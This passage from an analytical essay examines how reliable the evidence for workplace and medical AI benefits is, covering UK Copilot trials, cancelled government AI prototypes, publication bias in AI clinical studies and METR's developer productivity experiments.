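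The estimate that Copilot saved 26 minutes a day comes from a survey near the end of the trial, which 36% of licence holders answered. Each respondent picked a band, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints, counting the top band as 60 minutes. People who didn't use Copilot seem to have been less likely to answer the survey. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, but according to the usage data about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. The measures differ slightly, since someone could try Copilot in October and stop by December. If that 20% saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used it, the average falls from 26 minutes to about 21. If nobody outside the survey saved any time, it falls to 9.

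Ministers announced the result to Parliament on 2 June 2025 in a statement titled *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025). They called the methodology "robust" and presented the 26 minutes as time people had saved, without explaining that the figure was the users' own estimate. They did disclose that 17% of users had noticed no clear saving. Microsoft hosts a copy of the Government Digital Service report on its UK website, where it also serves as a customer story.

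### The diaries at Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade chose about 30% of its licence holders at random, which could have shown how much the volunteers' enthusiasm affected the results. Most of that advantage was lost because volunteers kept 82% of the 300 diaries, which means that roughly 35% of volunteers took part, compared with 18% of the randomly chosen staff. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and decided not to reweight the results. But with only 54 randomly chosen people in the sample, it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the tests it lists comparing the two groups do not include time saved.

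The diary questions were better than the cross-government survey's. For each task, people estimated how long it took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task without a licence. The department counted the time spent as a loss if they had discarded the output or done the task only because they had Copilot.

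The adjustments made a large difference for some tasks. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and image generation went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Multiplying each task's average by the number of times people recorded it gives a rough total for the week, equal to about 25 minutes a day per diary keeper after the adjustments and more than 50 minutes before them. Without the two extra questions, an evaluation could have reported twice the saving from the same diaries.

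To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and took under 13 minutes on average, against almost 42 for the others. They made slides faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the non-users scored 5. In Excel they were both slower and less accurate. The department concluded that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, and that bias had therefore had little effect. That conclusion is too generous, since the department itself described the Excel and slide results as conflicting with the diaries. The email results also differ, as diary keepers reported saving around 12 minutes per email, but Copilot saved 13 seconds in the timed sessions. With two or three people in each group, the sessions are too small to refute or confirm the diaries.

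The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and the six colleagues without licences interviewed for it had noticed no improvement. Civil Service World's *Copilot* gave the headline finding as "no productivity improvement", which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The department explained that measuring productivity gains had not been a key aim and that it had collected little data on them. Its plan did have a heading for productivity, but the questions under it were about time savings and extra work. The department's own announcement, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), describes the aim simply as finding out about time savings.

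### The 19 minutes at Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had the only large comparison group. It surveyed staff without licences whose grades and business areas resembled those of the users, and asked both groups about eight routine tasks. Before adjustment, users reported spending 10 minutes less on the tasks than staff without licences. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health raised the gap to 11 minutes, and adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19.

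Adjusting for enthusiasm increased the estimated saving, although it should have reduced it if enthusiasts exaggerate their savings. The Department for Work and Pensions suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks in the first place, which would hide part of the saving in the raw comparison. That is possible, and the analysts had committed to the full set of adjustments before collecting any data, so they did not pick the larger number after seeing both. But they asked users about their initial interest in Copilot only after months of use, when 77% were "extremely interested" in keeping their licences. The publicised figure therefore depends heavily on how well users remembered their initial interest, a weakness the department acknowledges.

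The 19 minutes is also an average over the eight tasks, not a daily total. The estimated savings ranged from 9 minutes a day on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information, and together they come to 155 minutes a day. That cannot be right as a total for a typical user, because only 30% of users thought that Copilot saved them more than an hour. Part of the confusion arises because the evaluators describe the measure as time saved in one place and as time spent in another.

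In *Copilot trial*, Markson (2026) reported that staff had saved 19 minutes a day and included approving quotations from a minister and the head of Microsoft UK. The article did not mention the unadjusted figure of 10 minutes or that the savings were self-reported.

### Why all three findings can be true

The time savings found by the cross-government trial and the Department for Business and Trade are much closer than their headlines suggest. The department's diaries imply a saving of about 25 minutes a day, compared with the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey that ministers celebrated. The department presented its result as small savings on individual tasks, while the cross-government trial reported a daily total. Both figures describe only people who chose to respond. If the licence holders who didn't respond saved nothing, the averages drop to about 8 minutes for the department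 and 9 minutes for the cross-government trial.

DWP's lower figure of 19 minutes measures something different from the Government Digital Service's figure, so it isn't evidence that Copilot worked less well at DWP. DWP also asked users how much time Copilot saved them per day. Scoring their answers roughly as the Government Digital Service did, with midpoints and a maximum of 60 minutes, gives about 37 minutes. That isn't evidence that Copilot worked better at DWP either, because the volunteers may have been keener.

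Staff can also save time without producing more. At the Department for Business and Trade, they spent some of the time they saved on strategic work, but also on training sessions and lunchtime walks. The Government Digital Service could not establish how users spent the time they saved. A department might also gain nothing measurable if a document that one person drafts quickly takes a colleague longer to read. The three evaluations therefore don't establish whether productivity rose, and they all rely on users' estimates of time, which can differ a good deal from timed results.

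The Department for Business and Trade warns against comparing its findings with other departments' results, and averaging the three headline figures would be meaningless. Together, they support at most the conclusion that many people who chose to use Copilot and to answer questions about it believed it saved them time on written work. There is also little published evidence from the other participating organisations. When DWP reviewed the published British evaluations in January 2026, it described only two, the cross-government one and the one from Business and Trade, although 12 organisations had taken part. Australia may have a similar gap, since the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* drew on six agencies' internal evaluations of a Copilot trial, while people from more than 50 agencies contributed.

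### A-cubed and Aigent

DWP also provides a well-known British example of AI projects that disappeared after being shown publicly. A-cubed searched official guidance for work coaches, the jobcentre staff who advise people claiming benefits. Aigent summarised evidence for decision letters about personal independence payments, a disability benefit. A third tool, Whitemail, scans incoming letters for signs that the writer is vulnerable. Mel Stride, then the minister in charge of DWP, said this technology "massively outperforms human beings", according to the Big Issue.

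In January 2025 the Guardian reported, based on freedom-of-information replies, that DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including A-cubed and Aigent. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, added that the department had highlighted both in November as examples of AI's potential. Whitemail, the third tool it had showcased, was still in use.

The contrast between November and January is less damning than it sounds. The Department for Work and Pensions showcased A-cubed in its *DWP annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024* (2024), which first came out on 22 July 2024. The department updated the web version on 13 November, mainly to correct errors elsewhere, and that probably explains the later date. The department also disclosed the end of A-cubed publicly. On 5 December 2024 the minister Andrew Western said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's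 *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), that the department had discontinued the prototype, that this was "standard practice", and that a successor called DWP Ask incorporated its lessons. But he said so only because a member of parliament had asked how the two tools differed. Someone who had read about A-cubed in the annual report would have had to follow written questions to learn that it had been discontinued.

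Officials told reporters that proof-of-concept projects are deliberately short and that not all are expected to last. This is a good defence of dropping them, because a department that kept every prototype would be either wasting money or trying only safe ideas. Judging by DWP Ask, A-cubed seems to have been useful enough to build on. Some coverage made the cancellations sound worse than the evidence allowed. Tech Monitor attributed the phrase "frustrations and false starts" to officials describing DWP's difficulties, but Toth traces it to a blog post by Laura Gilbert about the work of a different government AI team, which she ran.

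The defence is weaker at explaining why officials said so little. They argued that the lessons from short projects can be used later, but other teams can use them only if someone writes them down and passes them on. In October 2026 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that DWP was experimenting in valuable ways but needed to do more to share what it learned across the organisation. The costs of failure are also hard to trace. According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), when the department was asked what it had spent in five years on feasibility studies for projects of any kind that did not go ahead, it replied that it did not hold the figure centrally.

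The news coverage does not give the total number of prototypes DWP had tried, so readers cannot calculate what share the "half a dozen" dropped prototypes represent. Journalists also have more reason to follow up on a tool that ministers once praised, so the end of a prototype that nobody promoted can go unreported.

### When a cancelled project counts as a success

In May 2026 the British government closed four more AI tools that it had launched with some publicity sixteen months earlier. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) lists Redbox, which drafted briefings for civil servants; Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice; and Medguard, which supported pharmacists. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the minister Ian Murray said that the pilots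 had "successfully showed" how AI can improve efficiency. He added that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them and that their teams could now work on more urgent problems.

Murray's explanation is plausible, because commercial AI models improved so quickly over those months that an in-house briefing tool could have worked well and still not been worth maintaining. But ministers also described A-cubed as successfully completed, so a project can officially be a success whether it continues, is replaced or closes. A reader who counts announced successes learns almost nothing about how many tools are in use. Murray promised to share the findings through the government's AI Knowledge Hub. If they include how accurate each tool was and how many people kept using it, they will be much better evidence than the announcements made when the projects started and ended.

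In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Common reasons included doubts about whether a system worked, legal challenges, campaigns and critical press coverage. These cases are useful evidence that governments abandon systems for poor performance and not only because of public outcry. But the researchers could include a system only if its cancellation had left a public trace, and a lawsuit leaves a much clearer trace than a team quietly moving on to other work.

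*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Johnson and colleagues, is the earlier study of 40 cases that Chappidi and Singh describe. It has the same slant because Johnson and colleagues counted only algorithms abandoned because of actual or potential harm. They described a common sequence in which someone discovers the problem, publicity and negotiation follow, and then the decision is made to stop. Their definition suits their question of how campaigns against harmful systems succeed, but it would exclude Redbox, which was closed because better products had come along.

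Chappidi and Singh's own review is the best of the three for understanding why projects end, because it includes the less publicized reasons. None of the three can show how often projects end, because that requires a list of projects made when they begin.

### What official registers record

Britain has a register that might have served as that list. Since February 2024, government departments and their attached public bodies have had to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Under the standard, they publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Office assistants such as Copilot generally fall outside it, as would many prototypes for staff.

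Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. None described any of DWP's ongoing projects, according to Tech Monitor. That April a minister said the department was still finalising its records, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). If a news item reposted on a patients' forum in *UK: Disability benefits (UC, ESA and PIP)* is accurate, the department has since published at least one record, for a tool that looks for inconsistencies in benefit claims. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the committee that DWP had "rarely been proactive" in publishing information about its use of machine learning against fraud, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The charity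 had complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the report which showcased A-cubed described the department's technology only in general terms.

The government has also been late in acting on the committee's wider advice about AI. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) lists revised dates for six recommendations, most of them moved from early 2026 to autumn 2026 or later.

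Even a complete British register would leave much of the problem unsolved. Departments can mark a tool as retired, and the template has space for its benefits and the model's performance, but the department fills in those fields itself, usually before it knows how the tool has performed over several years. The register also omits prototypes dropped before their teams have written a record, the stage at which A-cubed and Aigent ended. Ministers direct attention to a shorter list. When a member of parliament asked in December 2025 which of departments' AI pilots had succeeded or failed, Murray began his reply with the projects that the government was promoting as the Prime Minister's Exemplars, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

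The United States comes closer to having a full count of government AI projects. Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and the 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700, including some still in development. The inventories have a category for retired uses, so a reader can compare consecutive years and count how many disappeared. A project that an agency started and dropped between two inventories can still be missing from both, and the military and intelligence agencies are largely exempt.

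In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it checked. A project that seems to have disappeared from an inventory may therefore have been renamed or removed to correct an error. Agencies describe the purpose and expected benefits of each use, but they do not have to report whether they achieved those benefits. The inventories can give a rough idea of how many federal AI projects end, but not of how well the surviving ones work.

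## Academic studies of deployed AI and their missing results

Medicine is the best field in which to find out how much academic evidence about AI goes missing, because its studies are listed in public databases called clinical trial registries. These lists are better than the ones the American government has of its AI projects. Researchers use a registry to describe a study and its planned measures, ideally before they enrol the first patient, and can later add the results. The entry stays there however the study turns out, so anyone can count the finished studies that have no results.

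*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000 and has accepted results since 2008. US law requires researchers to register certain trials of drugs, biological products and devices, and to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. For other studies, posting results is usually voluntary. Only 64% of 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities were registered by the month they began. A team that registers a trial only when a journal asks for a registration number already has something to publish, so late registration makes the share of trials with missing results look smaller than it is.

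*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) counted 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026, more than three quarters of them begun since 2020. Many of these studies don't examine AI used in patient care. About 38% test a system on past records, and another 21% run it silently alongside normal care, where it cannot affect what clinicians do. Only 30.5% are randomised. The registry also omits hospitals that bought a tool and used it without running a study.

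### How many AI studies report their results

*Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru et al., 2025) searched ClinicalTrials.gov for studies that mentioned AI or machine learning and that began and ended between 2010 and 2023. It found 842 completed studies, of which 357 were trials (researchers assign people to a treatment or tool) and 485 were observational (researchers only record what happens). It checked the registry for each study's results, then used the study's registration number to look for papers in PubMed and Scopus, two databases of journal articles. A study counted as disclosed if its results appeared in the registry or in a paper within three years of completion.

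The paper first gave a disclosure rate of 17.7% for all 842 studies. That rate unfairly included studies completed in 2022 or 2023, whose researchers had not had three years to report results. A month later, Maru and colleagues published a *Correction* that emphasized the 316 studies completed before 2021.

| Completed before 2021 | Studies | Results in registry | Results in a journal | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
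| All studies | 316 | 7.0% | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Trials | 136 | 11.0% | 25.0% | 30.1% |
| Randomised trials | 74 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 36.5% |

Subtracting the trials from the total leaves 180 observational studies, of which only 24 (13%) disclosed results. Among all 357 completed trials, those with more than 1,000 participants were published in a journal more often than smaller ones (31% against 17%). Publication therefore partly favours more rigorous research, which is somewhat reassuring, although a rigorous study does not necessarily have a favourable result.

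About 83% of the trials and 82% of the observational studies took place at a single centre. This limits what they can show about reliability elsewhere, because performance can vary between hospitals, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. Journals published 19% of the single-centre trials and 17% of the others, so single-centre studies dominate the literature because researchers mostly run them, not because journals favour them.

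### What the missing results can and cannot tell us

The 79% of trials classed as undisclosed may include some that succeeded and some whose results were published. Maru and colleagues could find a paper only if its registration number appeared in the title or abstract, in PubMed's field for trial numbers, or in a link from the registry. They assumed that researchers follow medical editors' advice to put the number in the abstract. Malički and colleagues, who searched for papers by hand, found that only 37% did.

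In *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, Alix-Doucet, Vinatier and colleagues (2024) audited 93 completed trials of all kinds at Rennes University Hospital in France. An automatic monitor had found results for 10 of them (11%). The team found main results for 36 (39%) by searching the hospital's own records and bibliographic databases and writing to the investigators.

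Even if Maru and colleagues found only 37% of the relevant papers, the share of the 316 studies with a journal article would be about 45% instead of 16.5%, so more than half would still have none. The 37% figure is probably too pessimistic, since they did not rely on abstracts alone.

Some of the missing results are just late. The published Rennes trials typically took three years to appear, and the share of the California universities' trials with reported results rose from 58% after two years to 81% after five. Preprints account for very few of the missing results, since Maru and colleagues found that eight of the 693 studies without disclosed results had appeared only as preprints.

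The search also included studies that used AI only as a method, such as a drug trial whose researchers analysed scans with machine learning. Maru and colleagues accepted a paper only if it mentioned AI in its title, abstract or keywords. If the drug researchers published their main result without mentioning the software, their trial could count as undisclosed. The 20.6% is therefore a rough lower limit for a mixed group of studies, not a measure of how often the makers of AI tools withhold results.

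It is also unclear whether results go missing more often in AI research than in the rest of medicine. Maru and colleagues call their 30.1% figure for AI trials notably lower than earlier figures for non-AI trials, and it is about half the 60.7% that one study found for cancer trials within two years. But they also cite a Spanish hospital where a similar share, 31% of approved trials, reached a journal within three years. *Current State of Clinical Trials for Keloid Management* (2026), a survey of research on raised scars, also matched registration numbers and found results for 13 of 52 completed trials, or 25%. The gap between cancer and AI trials may reflect the law more than the technology, because cancer trials often test drugs whose results researchers are legally required to post.

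Whether the missing results are worse than the published ones matters most for a reader's beliefs. Alix-Doucet and colleagues asked the Rennes investigators why they had not published. Lack of time was the most common answer, with 18 mentions, followed by logistical difficulties with 12. Only three blamed negative results. Yet the odds of publication were 4.7 times as high for trials with a statistically significant main result as for trials without one. Investigators who are short of time may prioritize the papers they expect a journal to want.

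An odds ratio of 4.7 means less than a 4.7-fold difference in the probability of publication. If a quarter of negative trials were published, for instance, 61% of positive ones would be, making positive trials about 2.4 times as likely to be published. The estimate is also imprecise (the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.7 to 14), and it comes from one hospital's trials, few of which can have involved AI. But it suggests that academic publication filters out negative results only moderately, far less than a vendor's website, which omits them all.

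### What the published trials report

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), the newest review of randomised AI trials, covers 54 trials in real healthcare settings, from software that spots growths during a colonoscopy to chatbots that help people quit smoking. Results were favourable to the AI in 40 trials (74%), showed no clear difference in nine, were mixed in four and were unfavourable in one. An earlier review of 39 trials, cited in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, found a similar share of favourable results (77%).

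If positive trials were 2.4 times as likely to be published as the rest, the 40 positive and 14 other published trials would imply that about 54% of all such trials were positive. Without publication bias, the share would be 74%. Even the higher share would not be suspicious in itself, because researchers tend to save randomised trials for systems that did well in earlier tests.

Results posted in a registry don't have to get past a journal editor, so they offer a small check on the direction of the bias. *A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees* (2025) found seven randomised AI trials with posted results, of which three (43%, well below 74%) had a significant main outcome. This is weak evidence, because if the true rate were 74%, a sample of seven would still include three or fewer significant results about 8% of the time. Formal tests for publication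 bias need more comparable trials than most reviews can find. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026) gathered 31 randomised trials and still had too few to run such a test.

The quality of the trials is also a concern. Ceccarelli and colleagues rated only 16 of the 54 at low risk of bias, 26 as raising some concerns and 12 at high risk. Going by their descriptions of each trial, the results favoured the AI in 11 of the 12 high-risk trials and roughly three quarters of the low-risk ones. There are too few trials to make much of this difference, but it is reassuring that most of the better trials favoured the AI too.

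Some of the evidence is hard to dismiss as a selection effect. Researchers tested colonoscopy software in several trials in different countries, and in most of them it helped doctors detect more growths. In an Italian trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 55% of patients with the software and 40% without it. In a British trial, the difference on the same measure narrowly missed statistical significance, and the trial's publication shows that not all disappointing results were withheld.

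The neutral trials are at least as informative for someone about to buy a system. In Denmark, researchers tested software that listens to emergency calls and recognises cardiac arrests with 85% sensitivity. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.7% of arrests, against 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance, and they often disregarded the alerts. A paper that reported only the software's accuracy would have left out whether the alerts helped dispatchers recognise more arrests, which is what mattered to patients.

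### Favourable wording in published papers

Most published papers about medical AI are not randomised trials. A large share describe prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing some condition. Selection also happens within these papers through what researchers call spin, which is reporting that gives readers a misleadingly good impression without stating anything false.

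*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examined 62 papers on cancer prediction models published in 2019. It found that 56% used language too strong for their evidence. In 15 papers, the results did not match the analyses described in the methods section. Thirteen had added analyses, and two had dropped some. One of those two teams planned five algorithms and reported two, and the other planned four models and reported only the "most robust". None of the 62 papers referred to a protocol that readers could check, so there may be other omissions that nobody could detect.

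The most common overstatement is to recommend a model for use because it scored well. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covered 152 papers from 2018 and 2019. In 21 of them, the abstract recommended using the model in daily practice, but 20 of those 21 had no external validation, meaning nobody had tested the model on data or at sites its developers had not used. This seems to me the most harmful kind of spin, because many clinicians read only the abstract.

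These papers are now old, and reporting guidelines have improved since. Spin also occurs outside AI research. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025) found possible or probable spin in 45% of 663 psychiatric abstracts. Despite the better guidelines, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) found in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* that the evidence for many AI applications in clinical laboratories still comes mainly from past data or from tests at the developers' own site.

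One of their examples is a robot that sorts blood tubes and catches labelling and handling errors, with a reported accuracy of 99.98%. The researchers ran the same 1,000 tubes, with errors they had planted, through the machine five times. One mistake in 5,000 attempts is impressive, but the test gives little evidence of how well the robot catches errors that the researchers didn't think to plant.

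In *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, Li, Zhang and Zong (2026) searched for work from 2020 to 2025 regardless of its results and reported that neutral or negative findings were scarce. AI models for strokes and aneurysms probably perform worse than simple clinical scores more often than the published findings suggest.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening avoided most of these problems. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

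Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from recalling more healthy women.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these are often more aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per thousand women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per thousand). The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.41), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

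The news release was less careful. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces the Lancet's announcement, opens by stating that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial did not establish any reduction. By the release's raw counts, screening found 76 more cancers with AI (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a disparity that the percentages obscure. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish the two, and Kristina Lång, who led the research, has called for studies of later screening rounds.

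Even so, the trial deserves much more confidence than a typical success story. The researchers registered it, so readers know to expect its results, and they specified the main outcome in the protocol. The analysis left out only 19 women. The researchers had already published favorable early results, including a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work, and they went on to report the outcome that could have undermined those results.

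The remaining doubts are about whether the result applies elsewhere. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. It is also famous partly because it went well, so although it is strong evidence about that system in Swedish screening, it is weak evidence about medical AI in general.

### Papers from outside medicine

No comparable registry exists for AI in law firms, factories, call centres or software companies. Researchers there can register a study voluntarily, as the team that tested legal research tools did, but without a list of all the studies that began, nobody can count those that were never published. Readers of a company's conference paper about a tool its engineers use therefore cannot tell how many similar projects went unreported, and the same is true of a vendor's customer story.

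Some evidence suggests that selection against negative results is severe. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat conventional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak version of the conventional method. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning performs worse. These studies were computing experiments, not deployments, but the researchers at least had standard methods to compare against, which many workplace studies lack.

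The same paper cites a comparison from psychology that gives some idea of how large the effect can be. Positive results appeared in 96% of ordinary papers but in only 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The odds of a positive result were therefore about 30 times as high in ordinary papers. Some of that gap must come from researchers reworking their analyses until they got a positive result, and some from bolder hypotheses in the Registered Reports. Nobody can make the same comparison for workplace AI until enough studies are guaranteed publication in advance.

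The published studies are often hard to use. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), reports of AI evaluations frequently don't make clear what the researchers did or how their findings compare with those of other studies. A law firm reading about another firm's AI tool generally has only the paper, whereas a hospital can look up a trial's planned outcome in the registry and see whether the paper reports it.

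## Productivity experiments and company surveys

Outside medicine, some of the most careful studies of AI at work are randomised experiments with software developers. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the keenest users cannot all end up in one group. But this happens after people have agreed to take part and, in some designs, chosen the tasks. If the people whom AI helps most decline to take part, even a well-run experiment will make AI look less helpful than it is.

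### A slowdown that developers did not notice

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran a widely cited experiment with AI tools from the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and paid the developers $150 an hour.

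Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and after finishing them they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and machine learning specialists predicted 38% less.

METR's experiment also relied on developers to report their own working times. But timing a finished task is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI, and the developers got that estimate wrong. Most surveys about time savings, including those in the British Copilot trials, ask for the same estimate.

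The choice of developers and projects probably made the result less favorable to AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well, which left an assistant less to contribute. Earlier experiments had often used tasks that favored AI. In one that found a 56% speed-up, developers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembles much of the code in the models' training data. Neither kind of task is typical of programming. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings or predict how later models would perform. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is a historical result.

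### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and explained why it did not trust them.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
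| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones in the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that some people presented the second experiment as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure came only from the ten returning developers, and the result for the 47 new ones was much less impressive.

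METR thinks the second experiment probably understates how much AI helped, partly because some developers refused to take part. By late 2025 many developers relied on AI agents, and a growing share didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. The experiment therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI.

Developers who did take part could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR does not know what share of tasks they withheld. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

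Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the other two take ten hours by hand and two hours with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts her working time from 36 hours to about 19, a saving of 47%. If she leaves the two long tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 5%. She has a good reason to leave them out, since the coin toss could oblige her to spend ten hours on a job that takes two with AI.

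METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers were paid less for doing tedious tasks by hand. METR believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and withheld tasks, but that the pay cut contributed. The pay cut may therefore explain some of the difference between the two experiments.

Selection continued after METR assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, which again would make AI look less helpful. Timing also became harder because developers waiting for an AI agent often worked on something else and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

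METR's argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, which is a weakness because in the first experiment they were wrong even about whether it saved them time. But people can misjudge the average effect and still have a fair idea of where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested this with METR's data. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have raised the average, although it can't show by how much, because the most extreme tasks never entered the data.

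METR also mentions that some developers said they now attempted different work, chosen to suit what agents do well, so the time saved on those tasks may overstate the gain in useful work. METR still considers its estimate a likely lower bound and thinks developers in early 2026 were probably working faster with AI than a year before. It calls the experiment "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, which seems right. The experiment best supports the conclusion that the 2025 slowdown no longer applied to these developers, without establishing any particular speed-up.

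### METR's later measurements

Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they have other selection effects. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. METR asked about value separately because people may use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to make an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the dashboard adds little to the project.

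Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier experiment, or they may have overcorrected for its results. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

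METR's survey and its second experiment probably err in opposite directions, because the experiment lost AI enthusiasts and the survey may have attracted them. Averaging their results would still make little sense, because the two studies covered different people doing different work, and the tools had improved by the time of the survey.

METR has since tried a design that removes some of these choices. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI on the same task, which was to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older one achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

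Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so reluctance to do so could not keep anyone from joining. METR set the only task, so participants could not withhold any. But a single task chosen by researchers may suit AI unusually well, especially if a computer can score it, for example by measuring a program's running time. Because the pilot compares two models with each other, it also cannot show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

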